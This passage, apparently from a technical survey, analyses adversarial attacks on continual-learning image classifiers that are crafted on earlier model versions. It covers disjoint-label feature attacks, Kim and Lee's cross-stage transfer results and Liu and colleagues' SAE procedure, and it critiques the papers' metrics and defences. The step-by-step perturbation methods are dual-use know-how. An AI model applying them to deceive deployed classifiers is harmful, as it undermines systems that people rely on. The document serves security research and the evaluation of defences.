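The first term rewards features that look like the proxy class. The second, which has a small weight η, rewards features far from those of the original image.

The feature-layer attack should transfer better to a model that has no classes for lizards, boats or spaniels. Such a model doesn't have the surrogate's exact boundaries between those classes, but it may still share features such as scales or fur.

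To test this, they grouped ImageNet classes in fives to make 30 broad classes, and split these into 15 for the surrogates and 15 for the targets. They trained two surrogates, attacked both at once with changes of at most 16/255 per pixel, and tested the images on six target models with different architectures. The rates below are averages over the six targets and count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, about 3,300 per target. The table shows seven of the eleven pairs in the easier of two such tests, in percent.

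| Answer the attacker wants | Proxy class | Targeted success, output layer | Targeted success, feature layer | Any wrong answer, feature layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 13.8 | 69.2 | 75.4 |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2 | 65.3 | 75.8 |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3 | 56.5 | 69.8 |
| Big cat | House cat | 11.3 | 54.1 | 74.1 |
| Beetle | Other insect | 8.1 | 32.0 | 68.0 |
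| Beetle | Spider | 2.5 | 5.7 | 45.9 |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1 | 2.1 | 59.9 |

The 69.2 percent for dogs counts an attack as successful if the target predicts either "terrier" or "retriever". The 65.3 percent for large vehicles has no such allowance. Inkawhich and colleagues note that the best targeted success rates in ordinary ImageNet tests with shared classes were about 50 percent. But those tests use 1,000 fine-grained classes, and hitting one of 15 broad classes is easier.

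Boats were also among the classes that corresponded most strongly to large vehicles, yet the attack almost never made the target answer "large vehicle." The target misclassified 59.9 percent of the altered images. If those errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, 4.3 percent of the altered images would have been labeled "large vehicle," about twice what the attack achieved. A strong correspondence shows that the target confuses real boats with large vehicles, but it doesn't guarantee that adding boat-like features to a picture of a monkey will have the same effect.

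In the harder test, the two sets of classes had less in common, because all the dogs were on the surrogate's side and all the cats and vehicles were on the target's. The best result was 44.8 percent, for large vehicles with trains as the proxy, while the result for boats was only 6.3 percent.

The starting image also affects how often the attack succeeds. In the snake attack, the model classified pictures of monkeys as snakes 84 percent of the time and pictures of clothing as snakes 32 percent of the time.

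Inkawhich and colleagues also used ImageNet surrogates to attack models trained on Places365, a scene dataset. Eight of the 20 class pairs they tested had the same class in both datasets, but a shared class didn't guarantee success. The feature-layer attack produced "barn", which was in both, 20.9 percent of the time, but it produced "campsite" 59.5 percent of the time using "mountain tent" as a proxy. Knowing a class name, or even having a surrogate that recognises the class, can help an attacker less than having a surrogate with the right features.

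Running the attack first can also make a query attack more successful. For one pair in the harder test, targeted success rose from 24 percent without queries to 81 percent after 1,000 queries. The same query method alone reached 30 percent.

### Aiming for a class that arrived later

Clara faces the same obstacle as the attacker in Inkawhich and colleagues' paper if she wants f_4, which has the added classes 6 and 7, to classify a 3 as a 7.

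If she follows their method, she waits for f_4 and runs images of 0 to 5 through it. If the owner's continual learning method works, f_4 labels nearly all of them correctly, so the matrix will match 0 with 0, 1 with 1 and so on, with almost nothing in the column for 7. Their method worked on the animal classes because the target had never learned the surrogate's classes and could only assign a lizard to some other class, whereas a continual learner is supposed to retain the classes it learned earlier.

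She could reverse the test and run public images of 7 through f_3, which wasn't trained on that digit. If f_3 classifies most of them as 1, she could use 1 as the proxy and change her 3 until f_3 classifies it as a 1. But f_4 can still output "1", so it will probably classify the altered image as a 1 too. The 69.2 percent for dogs is therefore a poor guide to attacks on a learner that was trained on spaniels first and terriers later, because that learner could still output "spaniel".

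An uncorrected bias towards new classes might help the attacker by pushing the prediction for an image that lies between 1 and 7 towards 7. In task-incremental learning, the original method would fit better, because a model given the information that an image belongs to stage 4 can only predict 6 or 7.

The feature-layer attack could avoid the need for the proxy. Its small extra classifiers take the surrogate's activations as input, and training them requires labelled images of a class, but the surrogate doesn't need an output for that class. Clara could use public images to train them to recognise 7s from f_3's intermediate features, then change her 3 until its features resemble those of a 7. This can work only if f_3's features separate 7s from other digits and f_4 still uses similar features. Inkawhich and colleagues trained these classifiers only for classes their surrogates already had,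 so their results don't measure how often the attack would work for a class the surrogate lacks.

Here the class list does help the attacker, because Clara can prepare this attack before the release only if she knows or guesses that 7 will be added.

### Five attackers compared

The table compares the attackers on queries and on most of the kinds of knowledge listed in the previous section. The white-box column follows Vassilev and colleagues' definition, and the cross-stage column covers the attackers described by Kim and Lee and by Liu and colleagues.

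| What the attacker has | White-box | Standard transfer | No-box | Disjoint-label (Inkawhich and colleagues) | Cross-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's current weights | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Weights of an earlier version | Not needed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Queries while preparing the attack | Not needed | No | No | A limited number, labels only, or a guess instead | No |
| Target's training data | Yes | Usually the same dataset | Similar data (Bose and colleagues) or up to 20 images (Li and colleagues) | No | No (Liu and colleagues); not mentioned (Kim and Lee) |
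| Target's classes | All | All, through the shared dataset | All (Bose and colleagues) or two (Li and colleagues) | Those that appear in its answers | At least those the earlier version knows; all for Liu and colleagues |
| Stage at which each class arrived | Does not apply to a fixed target | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes (Kim and Lee); first stage only (Liu and colleagues) |

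Only some pairs of attackers in the table can be ranked by strength. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's framework gives a precise test for this. Roughly, one attacker's knowledge dominates another's if the first attacker can derive everything the second has, using a feasible amount of computation. By this test, the standard transfer attacker dominates Li and colleagues' no-box attacker, because anyone with the full dataset can pick 20 images from it.

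The cross-stage attacker and the standard transfer attacker can't be ranked. Clara can't derive the owner's images of 6 to 9 from f_3. An attacker with the owner's complete dataset can train any number of digit classifiers, but has no practical way to reproduce f_3's exact weights without also knowing how the owner trained it, including the random choices. Clara and the disjoint-label attacker can't be ranked either. He has the current target's answers to a set of images, which Clara can't work out from f_3, but he can't use those answers to work out the old weights she has.

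If the test is applied strictly, even the current weights don't dominate the old ones, because an attacker generally can't recover f_3 from f_5. (Dynamically expandable representation is a partial exception, since f_5 contains the earlier feature extractors unchanged.) This matters little to an attacker who wants to fool f_5, who can compute the gradients directly from the current weights. The test compares what attackers know, and some of that knowledge may not help with the attack.

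## Untargeted attacks made on an earlier model

Clara's easiest goal is to make f_5 classify a 3 as any other digit. She uses f_3, which has an output for "3", to alter the image, and submits it once the owner has released f_5. Kim and Lee measured how often attacks like this succeed.

### The experiment

Kim and Lee trained four kinds of learner (iCaRL, GDumb, ER-ACE and ER-AML) on two benchmarks. Split-MNIST divides the ten digits into five stages of two classes, and they used a simple fully connected network for it. Split-CIFAR100 divides 100 classes of small colour photographs into ten stages of ten, and they used a deeper ResNet-type network for it. The target was always the final model, f_5 for digits and f_10 for photographs. They attacked it using the model from each earlier stage as the surrogate, and also directly, using the final model itself.

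The attacks were FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, with the limits given earlier (ε = 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for photographs). PGD took 40 steps on digits and 10 on photographs, with a step size of ε divided by the number of steps. On digits the step size is 0.0075, so a pixel reaches the limit only if all 40 steps push it the same way. Researchers usually let PGD take larger steps, so that it can change direction and still use the whole limit. Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, used steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, so four steps in one direction are enough. Kim and Lee's PGD is therefore closer to FGSM than PGD usually is, and the two attacks often have nearly the same success rate in their results.

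They define the attack success rate from stage a to the final stage T as

ASR(a→T) = Σ 1[f_T(x) = y] · 1[f_T(x′ₐ) ≠ y] / Σ 1[f_T(x) = y]

Both sums are over the test images x, with true labels y, from the classes that the learner had seen by stage a. The attacker computed the altered image x′ₐ on f_a, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of images that the final model classifies correctly before the attack, and the numerator is how many of those it gets wrong afterwards.

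Suppose the attacker has f_2, which was trained on the digits 0 to 3, and there are 4,000 test images of those digits. If f_5 classifies 3,200 of them correctly and the attack changes its prediction on 1,920 of those, the ASR is 1,920 / 3,200 = 0.60. The other 800 images don't count because f_5 misclassifies them even without the attack.

Leaving out images that were misclassified before the attack is sensible for a continual learner, which may get many old images wrong because it has forgotten them. But the ASR then doesn't show how accurate the learner was on clean images. A learner that classified 1,000 of the 4,000 images correctly and then misclassified 600 of those under attack would also have an ASR of 0.60. Kim and Lee tuned their learners to match published performance but don't report that accuracy.

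### How often the old model was enough

The table gives the ASR for PGD and AutoAttack from the first stage, from the stage just before the final one, and directly.

| Benchmark and learner | PGD, stage 1 | PGD, last stage but one | PGD, direct | AutoAttack, stage 1 | AutoAttack, last stage but one | AutoAttack, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST, iCaRL | 0.774 | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.774 | 0.751 | 0.953 |
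| Split-MNIST, GDumb | 0.072 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.150 |
| Split-MNIST, ER-ACE | 0.078 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.065 | 0.188 |
| Split-MNIST, ER-AML | 0.020 | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.006 | 0.070 | 0.176 |
| Split-CIFAR100, iCaRL | 0.702 | 0.857 | 0.891 | 0.648 | 0.663 | 0.928 |
| Split-CIFAR100, GDumb | 0.706 | 0.980 | 0.944 | 0.110 | 0.727 | 0.968 |
| Split-CIFAR100, ER-ACE | 0.840 | 0.796 | 0.821 | 0.443 | 0.487 | 0.862 |
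| Split-CIFAR100, ER-AML | 0.736 | 0.737 | 0.783 | 0.273 | 0.375 | 0.835 |

On photographs, an attacker with only the first version of the model could use PGD to fool the final version on at least 70 percent of the images counted, even after the learner had gone through nine updates and grown from 10 classes to 100. For iCaRL, the success rate was 0.702 for attacks made on the stage 1 model, compared with 0.891 for attacks made directly on the final model.

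Kim and Lee conclude that cross-stage attacks are effective on digits too, but only the iCaRL results support this. Against the other three learners, PGD succeeded on 2 to 8 percent of images from stage 1 and on 11 to 13 percent from stage 4. Even direct attacks on these learners succeeded on only 12.7 to 18.8 percent. These rates are strangely low for undefended networks when the attacker has the current weights and may change every pixel by 0.3. In the ImageNet results that Fenaux and Kerschbaum surveyed, an attack using the target's own parameters made undefended models misclassify nearly all images. Kim and Lee don't comment on the low rates or on why iCaRL is so different. Without an explanation, it's hard to know whether we can conclude much about the learning methods from the Split-MNIST results.

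The paper's discussion of Split-CIFAR100 gives the scores of an FGSM attack on GDumb as 0.697 from the stage 1 model and 0.836 directly, but those are iCaRL's scores. GDumb's are 0.701 and 0.802. The error doesn't weaken the paper's argument, because the correct scores put the attack from the old model slightly closer to the direct attack.

Their conclusion that later surrogates transfer better holds less widely than they suggest. With PGD on photographs, iCaRL's rate rises at every stage, but ER-ACE's falls from 0.840 at stage 1 to 0.796 at stage 9, and ER-AML's ends almost exactly where it began. GDumb's stays between 0.671 and 0.737 for eight stages and then jumps to 0.980.

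AutoAttack was the strongest direct attack on photographs for all four learners, but it was always weaker than PGD when made on an earlier model. Against GDumb it scored 0.968 directly and 0.110 from stage 1. This is likely because AutoAttack stops at the first image that the surrogate misclassifies, and one of its methods looks for the smallest change that causes an error. An image just across f_1's boundary may still be on the correct side of f_10's. FGSM, by contrast, always uses the full perturbation limit.

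Researchers designed AutoAttack to test a defence by attacking the defended model directly. An attacker with an old model would have no reason to choose it, so the FGSM and PGD success rates are a better guide to the danger. Some of that success may have little to do with the old model, though. A network that has learned 100 classes may classify many images with low confidence, and random noise of the same size could change some of its predictions. Kim and Lee report no test with random noise.

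### Which images the rates count

For ER-ACE on photographs, FGSM had a success rate of 0.836 when the attacks were made on the stage-1 model, f_1, and 0.795 when they were made directly on the final model, nine updates later. The higher rate may not mean that f_1 is better for making attacks, because the two rates cover different images. The stage-1 rate counts only the ten classes that f_1 knew, while the direct rate counts all 100.

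Split-CIFAR100 has 100 test images per class, so there are 1,000 for the ten oldest classes and 9,000 for the rest. Suppose f_10 classifies 500 of the 1,000 correctly and 3,500 of the 9,000. Suppose also that the old classes are easier to attack, as Khan and colleagues reported for other learners. The following invented numbers reproduce both published rates:

| Images f_10 classifies correctly | Attack from f_1 | Direct attack on f_10 |
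|---|---|---|
| 500 from the ten oldest classes | 418 fooled (0.836) | 450 fooled (0.900) |
| 3,500 from the other 90 classes | Not counted | 2,730 fooled (0.780) |
| Published rate | 418 / 500 = 0.836 | 3,180 / 4,000 = 0.795 |

On the same 500 images, the direct attack has a higher success rate than the transfer attack (0.900 versus 0.836). The direct attack's overall rate is lower than the transfer attack's only because it also includes 3,500 images that are harder to attack.

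The same problem affects every comparison between stages, since each stage adds classes to the count. It can also create a rising trend that looks like a steadily improving surrogate. For iCaRL on digits, the PGD rates from stages 1 to 5 are 0.774, 0.895, 0.927, 0.941 and 0.953. If there are 1,000 test images per digit and f_5 classifies them all correctly, the attack fails on 452 of 2,000 images, 420 of 4,000, 438 of 6,000, 472 of 8,000 and 470 of 10,000. The number of failures hardly changes while the number of images grows fivefold. A lower accuracy would shrink all five failure counts in proportion, as long as it was even across digits.

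This pattern would appear if nearly all the survivors were 0s and 1s and f_5 misread almost every altered image of the later digits, whichever version the attacker had used. In that case f_1 would be about as good a surrogate as f_5 for the two digits it knows, and the rise from 0.774 to 0.953 would come entirely from adding easy digits to the count. If the direct attack's survivors were spread evenly over all ten digits, the gap would be real. Results for each digit would show which is true, but Kim and Lee give only totals. Repeating the direct attack on each stage's set of images would also have made the two rates comparable.

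This correction does not explain why FGSM scored 0.972 against GDumb from stage 9 but only 0.802 directly. The stage-9 rate leaves out the last ten classes, which make up about a tenth of the direct count if f_10 is about equally accurate on all classes. Even if the direct attack had failed on every image from those ten classes, its success rate on the others would be at most about 0.89 (0.802 / 0.9), still below 0.972. Either the old model was the better surrogate for a one-step attack, or something went wrong in that run. The experiment needs repeating with other random seeds.

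### Similarity and complexity

Kim and Lee suggest that the attacks transfer because successive versions of the model are similar and because later versions are easier to fool. They tested both explanations only on Split-MNIST.

They compared each earlier model with f_5 using two similarity measures. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two models' weights, each treated as one long vector, point in the same direction. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations, and is high when the same images have similar activations to each other in both models. They computed CKA on images of the first stage's digits, which every version has learned. They plotted similarity against the ASR from each stage divided by the direct ASR. Later models were more similar to f_5, and their attacks transferred better.

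That explanation is plausible, but the correlation only weakly supports it. Each learner contributes only a handful of points, and anything that changes steadily from stage to stage would correlate with the success rate just as well. The ratio also has the counting problem described above, because its numerator covers the classes up to stage a and its denominator covers all ten digits.

Similarity can't be the whole story, they argue, because it is symmetric. f_4 is exactly as similar to f_5 as f_5 is to f_4, so if nothing else mattered, attacks should transfer equally well in both directions. With PGD they didn't:

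| Surrogate and target | iCaRL | GDumb | ER-ACE | ER-AML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_4 against f_5 | 0.941 | 0.109 | 0.118 | 0.127 |
| f_5 against f_4 | 0.843 | 0.047 | 0.108 | 0.094 |

Kim and Lee put the difference down to growing complexity. As classes accumulate, the learner has to fit finer boundaries between them, and the loss becomes steeper. They tracked this with two measures. One is the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the image:

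L_t = (1/N) Σ ‖∇ₓ J(θ_t, x_i, y_i)‖

where N is the number of images. A large L_t means that a small change to a typical image raises the loss a lot. The other is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights of the last layer. Both grew from stage to stage. In their account, similarity gives the versions a shared direction in which a perturbation can cross the boundary, and the steeper loss makes the later version more vulnerable to a push in that direction.

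The asymmetry is consistent with this, though the gap for ER-ACE is only one percentage point and is reported without margins of error. A simpler factor also contributes, which is that f_5 has ten possible answers and f_4 has eight, so f_5 can misclassify an altered image in more ways. Both measures of complexity also depend on the model's confidence as well as on the shape of its boundaries. When a model gives the right answer a probability close to one, the gradient and curvature of its loss are close to zero, so a learner whose confidence falls as classes accumulate would show the same growth. Which explanation is right matters to an owner who wants to know whether a more accurate learner would also be safer, but not to an attacker.

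### GDumb as a partial control

GDumb is an exception to Kim and Lee's argument about models that keep evolving, because it is designed to train the network from scratch each time. At least one public implementation, in the model-updating library Renate, reinitialises the model before training, according to its documentation. If Kim and Lee's version does the same, their GDumb results show how useful an old model is to an attacker when the new model doesn't inherit its weights.

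With PGD on photographs, attacks from stage 1 succeeded against GDumb at a rate of 0.706, close to the rates for iCaRL (0.702) and ER-AML (0.736), which, unlike GDumb, carry their weights forward. Only ER-ACE's rate was clearly higher, at 0.840. On digits, GDumb was about as hard to attack from an old version as ER-ACE, though easier to attack from stage 1 than ER-AML (0.072 against 0.020). So inherited weights don't seem necessary for a high success rate, and they don't guarantee one.

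AutoAttack's scores vary more between learners. On photographs, its attacks on the stage 1 model scored 0.110 against GDumb, which retrains from scratch, and between 0.273 and 0.648 against the three learners that inherit weights. If AutoAttack's images lie just across the surrogate's boundary, they can transfer only when the old and new boundaries nearly coincide, and inheriting weights would help keep those boundaries close. This comparison is at most weak evidence for that explanation, because the learners differ in much more than whether they restart.

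GDumb's versions aren't independent either, because their training data overlap. When a new class arrives, Prabhu and colleagues' sampler makes room by deleting random images from whichever class has the most. With room for 2,000 images, it would hold about 200 of each class after stage 1 and 20 of each after stage 10. The 20 left from each stage 1 class were all in the store at stage 1, so f_10 would share a tenth of its training images with f_1 and nine tenths with f_9. It would share eight tenths with f_8, so shared data can't easily explain why the PGD rate rises from 0.715 at stage 8 to 0.980 at stage 9. Training might also restart from the same random weights each time, which would make the versions more alike than two networks trained by different people.

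GDumb therefore can't replace the comparison that Kim and Lee left out, which would use a surrogate trained separately on the same classes. Such tests are routine elsewhere. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines whether a company could protect its detector by publishing a retrained copy and keeping the original private. The attacker then has a model that differs from the target only in the randomness of its training. Across 1,130 samples, attacks made on one such copy transferred to the target, and attacks made on several copies at once were nearly as successful as a direct attack.

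For the digit classifier, the equivalent would be to train a network g_3 from scratch on the digits 0 to 5, with the same method but a different random seed, and attack f_5 from both f_3 and g_3 using the same images. If f_3 scored 0.70 and g_3 scored 0.65, Clara would gain five percentage points from having the owner's old model. Ben, who knows the class names and can download digits, could reach 0.65 by training g_3 himself. If g_3 scored 0.20, the attack's success would depend mostly on whether old versions leak. Kim and Lee's results are compatible with either outcome.

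### Learners trained to resist attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the owner alters the training images with an attack such as PGD and trains the model to classify them correctly. A continual learner can lose this protection over time, just as it can lose other knowledge. Kim and Lee used Split-CIFAR100 to test three methods meant to preserve it.

Task-aware boundary augmentation (TABA) stores old images that PGD can push across a decision boundary, and blends images from different stages to make extra training examples. Cho and colleagues proposed FLAIR, which addresses two other difficulties.

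The first comes from training on altered images of new classes. Suppose the digit classifier is learning 6 and 7, and PGD alters a 6 so that the model classifies it as a 5. Ordinary training lowers the model's score for "5" on that image, which damages what it had learned about 5s, while distillation pushes to keep that score unchanged. FLAIR avoids the conflict by letting the new-class part of the loss adjust only the outputs for 6 and 7.

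FLAIR also tries to keep the model as insensitive to small changes as it was before the update. For each training image, it measures how far the alteration δ moves the outputs:

Δf_t = f_t(x + δ) − f_t(x) ≈ ∇f_t(x)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_t(x)δ

where H_t is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. It then penalises the difference between Δf_t and Δf_{t−1}. If the alteration lowered the old model's score for "1" by 0.4, the new model pays a penalty for a drop of 2. Since Δf depends on both the slope and the curvature, matching it preserves both without the expense of computing them. FLAIR+ adds random distortions of the training images to make up for the shortage of old data.

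The defences lowered the success rates but left the learners vulnerable. Kim and Lee give the example of FGSM from stage 9, which still had an ASR of nearly 50 percent, compared with 73.1 to 97.2 percent against the undefended learners.

This looks like a failure against cross-stage attacks in particular, but the same defences are also weak against direct ones. In Cho and colleagues' own tests on Split-CIFAR100, with 2,000 stored images, accuracy fell as follows:

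| Learner | Clean images, percent | PGD, percent | AutoAttack, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL with adversarial training | 36.47 | 9.73 | 8.20 |
| TABA (Cho and colleagues' version) | 28.44 | 8.02 | 7.16 |
| FLAIR | 38.66 | 17.04 | 13.45 |
| FLAIR+ | 38.04 | 18.03 | 14.43 |

Direct PGD cut FLAIR's accuracy from 38.66 to 17.04 percent, so it fooled the model on at least 56 percent of the images the model had classified correctly. By comparison, a success rate of nearly 50 percent for attacks made on the previous version is unsurprising, though the comparison is loose because the attacks and the sets of classes differ.

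Adversarial training could help an attacker who has an old version of the model. *Defense That Attacks* reports that attacks computed on adversarially trained models transfer significantly better than attacks computed on ordinary ones. If the owner has adversarially trained every version, the attacker's stolen copy is adversarially trained too, and may be a better surrogate for the current model.

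The other reason is specific to FLAIR, which deliberately makes each version react to perturbations as the previous one did. Cho and colleagues measured the average distance between the final model's gradients and those of earlier versions. On Split-CIFAR100 it was 0.49 for FLAIR and 1.83 for plain adversarial training. Part of the difference may reflect smaller gradients. But if similarity between versions is what makes attacks transfer, as Kim and Lee believe, a defence that preserves the old gradients also keeps the old model useful to an attacker. Testing this would require attacking a FLAIR-trained target from three surrogates: its own earlier version, an undefended earlier version, and an independent model trained with FLAIR.

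Newer defences don't address this problem. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2025) begins with the accuracy that a replay learner loses on clean images under adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 in five stages, adversarial training cut clean accuracy from 48.80 to 22.42 percent, while raising accuracy under PGD from 0.27 to 15.72 percent. An ASR doesn't reflect that loss, because it excludes images the model gets wrong without an attack. The proposed method adjusts the output scores so that altered new images do less damage to old classes, and keeps stored images that are harder to push over a decision boundary. The score adjustment alone recovered about 15 points of clean accuracy. The paper tests the method with PGD, AutoAttack and the query-based attack RayS, all aimed at the current model.

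*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) and *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both study a model that must learn to resist new kinds of attack over time, not one that gains new classes. They are therefore less relevant here than their titles suggest.

### When new classes resemble old ones

A perturbation computed on f_a does not depend on which classes the owner adds next, but its effect on later models may. Bunzel and Schwarte (2025), in *Evasion Attacks in Continual Learning*, studied FGSM and PGD on a class-incremental learner for CIFAR-10. They found that adversarial examples generated during training largely kept their effect through later stages, but the success rate rose or fell depending on how similar the new classes were to the ones already learned.

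Bunzel and Schwarte's approach is closer to a real attacker's situation than Kim and Lee's, which fixes the target and varies the age of the surrogate. Bunzel and Schwarte looked at what happens to a set of prepared images after each update, which is what an attacker who has to wait wants to know.

Adding a similar class could push the rate either way. Suppose the attacker has altered a picture of an automobile so that the current model calls it a ship, and the owner then adds trucks. The new class may take over the region where the altered picture lies, so that the model calls it a truck, which is still wrong, and the attack still succeeds. Or training the model to tell trucks from automobiles may shift the boundary around automobiles so that the altered picture falls back inside it, and the attack fails.

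Knowing the coming classes could therefore help even in an untargeted attack, by letting the attacker choose which images to use. Suppose an attacker has two batches, automobiles and birds, and knows that trucks come next. To use invented numbers, if 90 percent of one batch and 70 percent of the other will still work after the update, choosing a batch at random gives 80 percent on average, while using the knowledge to choose the better batch gives 90. For an untargeted attack, this is a more direct use of class knowledge than anything in Kim and Lee's experiment, and it requires knowing only the classes still to come, not the order in which the old ones arrived.

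An attacker can use this effect only if she is free to choose which images to attack. Clara, who needs one particular 3 misread, could only estimate her chances. She also has to predict which way the effect will go, and the names of the new classes won't always tell her. She could learn more by running public images of the new class through her old model to see which of its classes they resemble. If she can wait until the release, she doesn't need to predict the effect, because she can submit one altered image from each batch and see which still works.

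This persistence helps an attacker who will accept any wrong answer. Targeted attacks are less durable. Their effect often fades as the learner takes on new classes, so Liu and colleagues set out to improve them.

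## Targeted attacks made with the full list of classes

Liu and colleagues propose an attack called SAE, for "sustainable adversarial example". The attacker wants one perturbation that makes every version of the model classify any image as, for example, a bicycle, as the learner grows from 10 classes to 100.

### Why targeted attacks fade

To make a model classify an image as a bicycle, an attacker has to push the image into the region the model assigns to bicycles, and that region moves when the owner trains the model on new classes. A change to the image that worked on f_1 may then have the wrong direction or size for f_2. Liu and colleagues call this domain drift. They write that after an update, most perturbations either send images into a different wrong class or become harmless noise. In their opening example on CIFAR-100, an existing attack that imitates general features of the target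 class kept its success rate above 20 percent for at most 30 added classes.

Overfitting to the surrogate makes this worse. An attack that takes many small steps along one model's gradients comes to depend on details that other models don't share. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, show the effect between fixed networks. They computed a multi-step version of FGSM on one network, ResNet-50, and it fooled that network on 99.6 percent of images but another, Inception-v3, on only 17.7 percent. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, raised the second figure to 37.4 percent. It keeps a running total of the gradients,

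g^(τ+1) = μ · g^τ + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁

and follows the sign of g instead of the sign of the latest gradient. The factor μ sets how much the earlier steps count. Those figures are for untargeted attacks, but MI-FGSM also has a targeted form, which Liu and colleagues use as a baseline.

A targeted attack also depends on whether the learner has retained the target class. If a later version has forgotten the bicycle class and never predicts it, no perturbation is likely to produce that prediction.

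### How SAE builds its perturbation

SAE starts from random noise and improves it over 50 passes through the public images. If the attacker wants "bicycle" and the next public image shows a fish, one step goes roughly as follows:

1. The attacker uses f_1 to check that the picture doesn't already resemble a bicycle, and skips it if it does.
2. The attacker makes two copies, one with the perturbation and one without, and randomly rotates, rescales, shifts and partly covers them.
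3. As in Xu and colleagues' attack, the attacker compares the picture's movement in CLIP's space with the direction from "fish" to "bicycle". The second comparison is with the direction from "fish" to the average of the other 99 class names.
4. The attacker also runs the perturbed copy through f_1 and records the probabilities.
5. The attacker adjusts the perturbation to lower the sum of two losses, and cuts back any pixel change larger than 32/255.

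The CLIP loss is

L_CLIP = −log( s_target / (s_target + s_other) )

where s_target is the cosine similarity between the picture's movement and the "bicycle" direction, and s_other is the same for the averaged names. Lowering the loss pulls the picture towards the target's name and away from the rest. As printed, the formula fails when a similarity is negative, because the logarithm may then be undefined. Xu and colleagues, who call their attack UnivIntruder, avoid the problem by taking the exponential of each similarity first. They also compare the target with every other name separately, not with an average.

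The loss from the first model is

L_f₁ = −log p_target − Σ log(1 − p_k)

where p_k is the probability f_1 gives to class k, and the sum covers the classes other than the target. It is small when f_1 is confident of "bicycle" and of nothing else. Liu and colleagues include it because many continual learners try to preserve the behaviour of earlier versions, so f_1's gradients should stay partly valid.

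The filter in step 1 is meant to remove pictures that contain the target under another label. For example, a photograph labelled "bicycle" often shows a road, which interferes with the optimisation if the target is "road". The attacker averages f_1's features over some typical images of the target and drops any public image whose similarity to that average, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.7. Liu and colleagues say the typical images can come from the public collection, but they also define that collection as having no images of the target class. The attacker must therefore find a few elsewhere, which is easy for a class such as bicycles. The computation is also light enough that they ran everything on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

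### Where the future names enter

In every test, the target is one of the ten classes that f_1 already knows, so the attacker uses the names of the 90 future classes only as answers to steer the model away from.

In practice, the names of future classes can affect the losses only through CLIP, where they make up 90 of the 99 names in the average. They have little or no effect on L_f₁, even though its sum runs over all the other classes. A model trained on ten classes normally has ten outputs, so only nine terms of the sum exist. Even if the owner had built the network with 100 outputs from the start, f₁ would have learned to give the unused 90 almost no probability, and their terms log(1 − p_k) would be close to zero.

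The attacker also uses the owner's list to remove every class on it, including the future ones, from the public images. This keeps the experiment fair but probably doesn't help the attack, since leaving some of those images in would only make the attacker's data more similar to the owner's. The data are already fairly similar in the ImageNet-100 test, where the public images come from the other 900 classes of the same ImageNet collection.

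Xu and colleagues tested how accurate the class names have to be when attacking fixed models. Dropping all the non-target names lowered UnivIntruder's success rate by 13 to 29 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by 50 to 60 points on ImageNet. But rough names worked almost as well as exact ones. Replacing "airplane" with "jet-powered aircraft", and the other names with similar paraphrases, lowered the success rate by less than five points. Adding 1,000 irrelevant names to the list lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

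An attacker who doesn't know the future classes could therefore pad the list with plausible guesses without weakening the attack much. Xu and colleagues didn't test a padded list that is missing some of the true names, which is the list such an attacker would have. SAE may be even less sensitive to the exact names, because each one counts for about 1 percent of an average. The average of 90 other everyday nouns might well point in nearly the same direction.

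### Results as the learner grows

Liu and colleagues tested SAE against nine learners on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, each split into ten stages of ten classes. They repeated the attack for each of the ten original classes as the target. Their measure, the sustainable attack success rate (SASR), averages over all stages:

SASR = (1 / (M · C)) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ fᵢ(xⱼ + δ) = target ]

Here M is the number of stages, C is the number of test images and δ is the perturbation. If the model classifies 90 percent of perturbed images as "bicycle" at stage 1 and 45 percent at each of the other nine stages, the SASR is 49.5 percent. Unlike Kim and Lee's success rate, the SASR also counts images that the model misclassified before the attack.

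Averaged over learners and targets, SAE's SASR was 50.07 percent on CIFAR-100 and 29.71 percent on ImageNet-100. Both figures include stage 1, when the attacker has the model under attack. Liu and colleagues report 35.45 percent without that stage. They don't name the dataset, but this must be the average of the two datasets, which is 39.89 percent with stage 1 included. (If it were CIFAR-100 alone, the success rate at stage 1 would have to be 182 percent.) The drop from 39.89 to 35.45 percent implies that SAE succeeded on about 80 percent of images at stage 1.

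The 31.28-point advantage that the abstract gives for SAE is over the average of six earlier attacks, several of which barely worked. Over the best earlier attack on each dataset, SAE's advantage was 17.58 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.87 on ImageNet-100.

Results for Finetune, a learner with no protection against forgetting, can be used to estimate how each attack did before and after the first update. Finetune's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over the stages, was 26.23 percent, about what a model would score with 90 percent accuracy on the newest ten classes and zero on all the others. After stage 1 it almost never predicts an old class, so an attack's SASR against it is about a tenth of the attack's success rate at stage 1. SAE's SASR against Finetune was 9.38 percent on CIFAR-100, which suggests a success rate of about 94 percent at stage 1.

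The table applies this to SAE and two of the earlier attacks, on the rough assumption that f_1 is equally easy to attack whichever learner produced it. All figures are percentages, and those for separate stages are estimates.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | CIFAR-100, SASR | Stage 1 | Later stages | ImageNet-100, SASR | Stage 1 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | f_1 | 21.64 | 73 | 16 | 20.84 | 98 | 12 |
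| UnivIntruder | Class names, CLIP, public images | 32.49 | 49 | 31 | 2.11 | 3 | 2 |
| SAE | All of these | 50.07 | 94 | 45 | 29.71 | 60 | 26 |

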